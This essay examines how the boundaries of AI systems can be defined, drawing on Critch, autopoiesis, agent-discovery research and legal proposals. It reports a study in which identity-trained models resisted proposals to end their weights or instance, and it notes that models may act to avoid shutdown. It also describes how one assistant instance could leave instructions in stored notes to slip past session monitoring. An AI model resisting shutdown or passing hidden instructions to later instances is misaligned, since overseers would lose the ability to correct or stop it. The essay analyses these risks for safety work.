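In his online post *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes boundaries as a concept missing from game theory and bargaining theory. His examples in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border, so he mixes boundaries that living systems produce with ones that people stipulate.

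Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior, which he calls its viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera from the environment. The environment acts on the system through the passive part of the boundary, and the system acts on the environment through the active part. Together, the boundary and viscera must carry out a decision-making process that keeps all these conditions true. This requirement resembles autopoiesis, but the system maintains a way of making decisions rather than the production of its components.

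Critch measures how well a boundary separates the two sides by the information that gets past it. Let V, A, P and E be the present states of the viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment, and let V′, A′, P′ and E′ be their states one step later. Then at each step:

- infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
- exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits we learn about X from Y when we already know Z. If both quantities are zero at every step, the environment affects the viscera only through the passive boundary, and the viscera affect the environment only through the active one.

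Critch assumes the division into viscera (V), active boundary (A), passive boundary (P) and environment (E), then uses formulas to test it. Suppose an operator tosses a coin and writes the result in an assistant's notes file. If the notes belong to the viscera, one bit has infiltrated and the edit is an intrusion. If they belong to the passive boundary, where the assistant will read them at the next step, nothing has infiltrated and the edit is an ordinary perception.

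Searching for the division with the least leakage would not remove the choice. If we put the whole world inside the system, both quantities are zero because no environment is left. The search therefore needs another rule, as the search for closed sets of reactions did.

The length of a time step also matters when Critch's definition is applied to an assistant, though he doesn't consider it crucial. With very short steps, a user's message reaches the passive boundary at one step and changes the viscera at the next, so it is a perception. With steps of an hour, the message can arrive and take effect between one step and the next, so its effect counts as infiltration. The measure of infiltration also depends on which histories are likely, so an operator who could rewrite the notes but never does adds nothing to it.

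Critch then uses boundaries to say what it means to treat a living system well. When two single-celled paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, he does not count this as a violation if each opens according to its own decision rule. He speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop norms of respect for boundaries, because the parties can share concepts such as information and causation more easily than they can share tastes. He therefore thinks preserving boundaries has a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning". This seems right for people who have accepted the same division, since they can check one another's calculations.

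A later post, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, condenses Critch's definition. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes two other groups of variables independent of each other once we know its values. The post starts with separate diagrams of a human and the environment changing over time and only then turns to what lies between them, so the reader has already separated the two before considering the boundary.

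In a safety plan posted in December 2022, David Dalrymple hoped that people could state conditions in a formal model of the world that would be sufficient to prevent a catastrophe, and he cited the work on boundaries as a reason for optimism. Under such a plan, whoever decides which variables in the model represent a person takes that person's boundary as given.

These proposals have more support when the boundary belongs to a person than when it belongs to the AI system. A human body produces most of its own skin and repairs it, so if boundaries are defined by what a system produces, a rule against crossing the body's boundary can refer to the skin. An AI system produces much less that such a rule could refer to.

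### The 1980 book's rule for machines

Maturana and Varela hold that an observer sets the boundary of a machine whose product is something other than itself. An AI assistant produces text, code and instructions to other programs. It does not produce the chips it runs on or, while people are using it, its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. It fails the fifth step of the six-point key because its own interactions do not make a boundary. The boundary of such a system is therefore stipulated, and its designers could have chosen it without the concept of autopoiesis.

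AI systems arguably already produce some of what they depend on, and a future system might train its own successor. But making a successor is closer to reproduction, which is not part of Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis. A system that rented its own computers, restored its own damaged files and retrained its own weights would be a better candidate for autopoiesis. It would still rely on others to make its chips, and critics would argue about whether chips count as supplies or components.

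Under the rule, some statements about the assistant's boundary are still matters of fact. Changing the weights changes the replies whether or not anyone regards the weights as part of the assistant. Causal facts like this can support a frame-relative boundary, but that boundary then comes from the causes and the chosen frame, not from autopoiesis.

### One deployed assistant

Consider a hypothetical assistant that a company runs on its own servers. Five things might belong to it:

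- the weights, which stay fixed until the company releases a new model
- the running instance, meaning the process that handles one conversation, with its working data
- the stored memory, a file of notes that the assistant reads when a conversation starts and can add to
- the tools it can use, such as a calendar and a web browser
- the operators, who restart it after a crash and install new models

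The timescale might be a token, a session or a model release. A model produces a token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a fraction of a second. A session is one conversation. The last column of the table covers several months, including the replacement of one model by the next.

| What counts as part of the assistant | One token | One session | One model release to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
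| Whatever can affect its replies during the period | Weights, instance | Weights, instance, memory, tools; operators if they restart it | All five |
| Whatever lasts from start to finish | All five | All five, unless the instance crashes | Memory, tools, operators |
| Whatever its own running makes or changes | Instance | Instance, memory | Memory |

Each entry is a fact about the system that someone could get wrong. A security engineer who left the tools out of the middle column of the first row would miss a way for a malicious web page to change the replies. But a customer who has used the assistant through three releases may reasonably say it is the same assistant because it still has her notes, and on that view the weights were never essential to it.

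We get another answer if we look for closure. As the model processes each token, it stores results that it uses for later tokens. If we count the weights, chips and electricity as supplies, this computation keeps itself going, much as two of the toy cell's reactions did in a rich broth. But if we wipe the stored results, another server can recompute them from the transcript and continue, so wiping them is not like puncturing a membrane.

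Over a longer period, the instance can't replace the weights or restart itself after a crash, so the operators do both. If the company pays them from what the assistant earns, the smallest closed set includes the company's staff and finances, and each model is a replaceable part of that set, like a red blood cell in the body.

### Counting AI systems

Philosophers who ask whether AI systems have minds have to decide where one mind ends and another begins. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself, partly because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, since a company may process successive inputs of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves several conversations at once.

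This leaves the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that successive steps in a conversation have little in common except the transcript and similar weights. They point to the results the model stores from earlier positions. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to those positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good argument if the flow of information inside the system unites a mind. But a consistent character might matter more, and Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on the personas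 that models adopt. They accept that no single answer may prove clearly correct.

Ordinary users can use an AI system without deciding where its boundaries lie. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists similar questions about models, runs and conversations, then points out that someone can recognize the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, without having considered any of them.

Courts may have to decide where one AI agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs to trace each AI action to a responsible human, and also to separate one AI agent from another so that penalties affect the agent that misbehaved. It imagines twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna takes the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has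 to treat them as a single agent and punish both. The paper therefore draws the boundary around a coherent set of goals, however many copies or models share it.

On this view, a developer can protect the wrong thing. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models may act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues object that this won't work if the agent is an instance, a conversation or a group of cooperating copies rather than the weights.

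Their own solution is a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could act only by using a digital certificate. They expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because a mistake would lose them money and computing power. The A-corp's members would then help to maintain its boundary, which is closer to self-individuation than anything in the table above. But this is a prediction, since no A-corp exists, and the certificate would have authority only because legislators granted it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) is more open about stipulation, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve a practical problem.

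One way to find an AI system's boundary might be to ask the system where it ends. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how easily training can change the answer. They trained separate versions of five openly available models, each to identify with one of five things: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training text for each identity was 1,200 short exchanges that stated what "I" refers to but expressed no preferences or intentions. They then asked the models to approve or reject proposals that would end one of the five things and leave the others alone.

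Models trained to identify with one thing rejected the proposal to end it more often than the untrained versions did. The rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for the instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In most cases the models became more willing to accept the loss of the other things, so the training had not simply made them resist change.

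The same training affected how models treated copies. Untrained models accepted an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. Models trained to identify with their weights did so in 70 per cent of responses, and those trained to identify with the instance did so in none. When asked whether to shut down the current deployment and delete its weights, the models trained to identify with their weights agreed 74 per cent of the time if an identical deployment would take over, but 18 per cent if an unrelated one would.

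The models made these choices in written scenarios, and they might behave differently with real control over a computer. But the researchers had chosen the boundary that each model went on to defend, so the results still count against treating a model's answer as independent evidence of its boundary. By contrast, penicillin bursts a growing bacterium regardless of where a biologist draws its boundary.

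### Finding agents by experiment

Another approach is to look for agents in the causal structure of a system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed what they called the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. A rock that happens to block a pipe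 is not an agent, because it won't adapt to a wider pipe.

Kenton and colleagues turned this test into an algorithm and proved that it identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions. But somebody has to supply the variables, and they acknowledge that what counts as a decision is "frame-dependent". The result also depends on the timescale considered. A thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained AI policies similarly, because these stay fixed unless the developers retrain them.

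*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work and criticizes it. In an example much like the mouse, the earlier algorithm finds an agent only if the model includes extra variables for how each part behaves, even though the models with and without them are essentially the same. The newer method doesn't use those variables, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. That removes one arbitrary choice, but the modeller still has to choose the remaining variables.

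Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take a four-part account of agency, drawn largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each part depends on a commitment made by whoever applies it. They call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues' argument about individuality is the most relevant to boundaries. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. Abel and colleagues say we could similarly draw the boundary of a thermostat in several ways. They also cite the computer scientist Nan Jiang, who considered a learning program that uses a neural network. The agent might include the whole network and the program's random number generator, or only the last few layers. An agent that includes the generator acts partly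 at random, while one that excludes it receives a random number and responds to it predictably. Jiang showed that important quantities, including the best policy, can depend on where we draw the boundary.

The remaining arguments concern what the system does once it has a boundary:

- An agent must be the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall, while a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. Following Kenton and colleagues, Abel and colleagues argue that the answer depends on which causal variables we include.
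- An agent must have goals. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. And any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, since no action then does better than another. We need some further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
- An agent must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

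Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical. They leave a formal definition of a frame, a proof, and the question of how to choose a frame for later work. Their examples support frame dependence better than they support the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. In Bohr's example, whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it depends on what the person is doing with it, so the activity gives a reason to choose one frame over another.

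Abel and colleagues also weaken the individuality condition when they restate it. Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to define its own individuality, but Abel and colleagues require it only to have a boundary, which an observer then selects. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a bacterium fails to individuate itself. It is much more convincing for learning programs and thermostats, which don't produce themselves.

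### Engineering and guarantees

One reply is that frame-relative boundaries are good enough for engineering. A team that wants to stop an assistant from leaking customer data can draw a boundary around the instance and record whatever crosses it, without knowing what the assistant really is. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use variables they know how to measure and change. A second team using the same variables should then be able to check the first team's results.

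A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the system it assumes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their rewards. If a designer's diagram treats only the critic as an agent, a standard analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Kenton and colleagues say this is false in any practical sense. Their algorithm finds two agents, and a less detailed diagram that treats the whole program as one agent also gives the expected result. The designer would reach the wrong conclusion because of the diagram, even if the calculations were correct.

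The same thing can happen with the hypothetical assistant. Suppose tests show that nothing leaves an instance during a session except through tools that the company monitors. If the testers treated the stored notes as part of the assistant, they may not have recorded what it wrote in them. One instance could then leave instructions for the next, and the guarantee would hold for each session but fail over a month. The first reply shows that engineers don't need a unique boundary, but they need to check their conclusions against other reasonable boundaries, especially over longer periods.

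None of these writers sets out what someone should specify before drawing a boundary around an AI system. The following list is an inference from the cases above and from the disagreements over cells and gliders:

1. The components, and which of the things they rely on count as supplies.
2. The relation that makes something part of the system, such as affecting its replies, lasting as long as it does, being its product or sharing its goals.
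3. The period over which the relation has to hold.
4. A rule for choosing when several boundaries meet these conditions.
5. Who can change any of these choices, and whether they can do so after something goes wrong.
6. An observation that would show the boundary to be in the wrong place. If there is none, the boundary is stipulated, and whoever drew it should admit this.

A borrower who still wants to call the system autopoietic should also name the components and relations involved, as Whitaker asks.

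The company that promised an off switch could apply the list by defining the assistant as every process that runs its weights, every process those processes start, and the stored notes, from installation until the company deletes the weights. It would count electricity and chips as supplies, and it would have to publish any change to the definition in advance. Staff could test the switch each month. If they found a program outside the definition still acting on the assistant's notes an hour later, they would know the boundary was too narrow.
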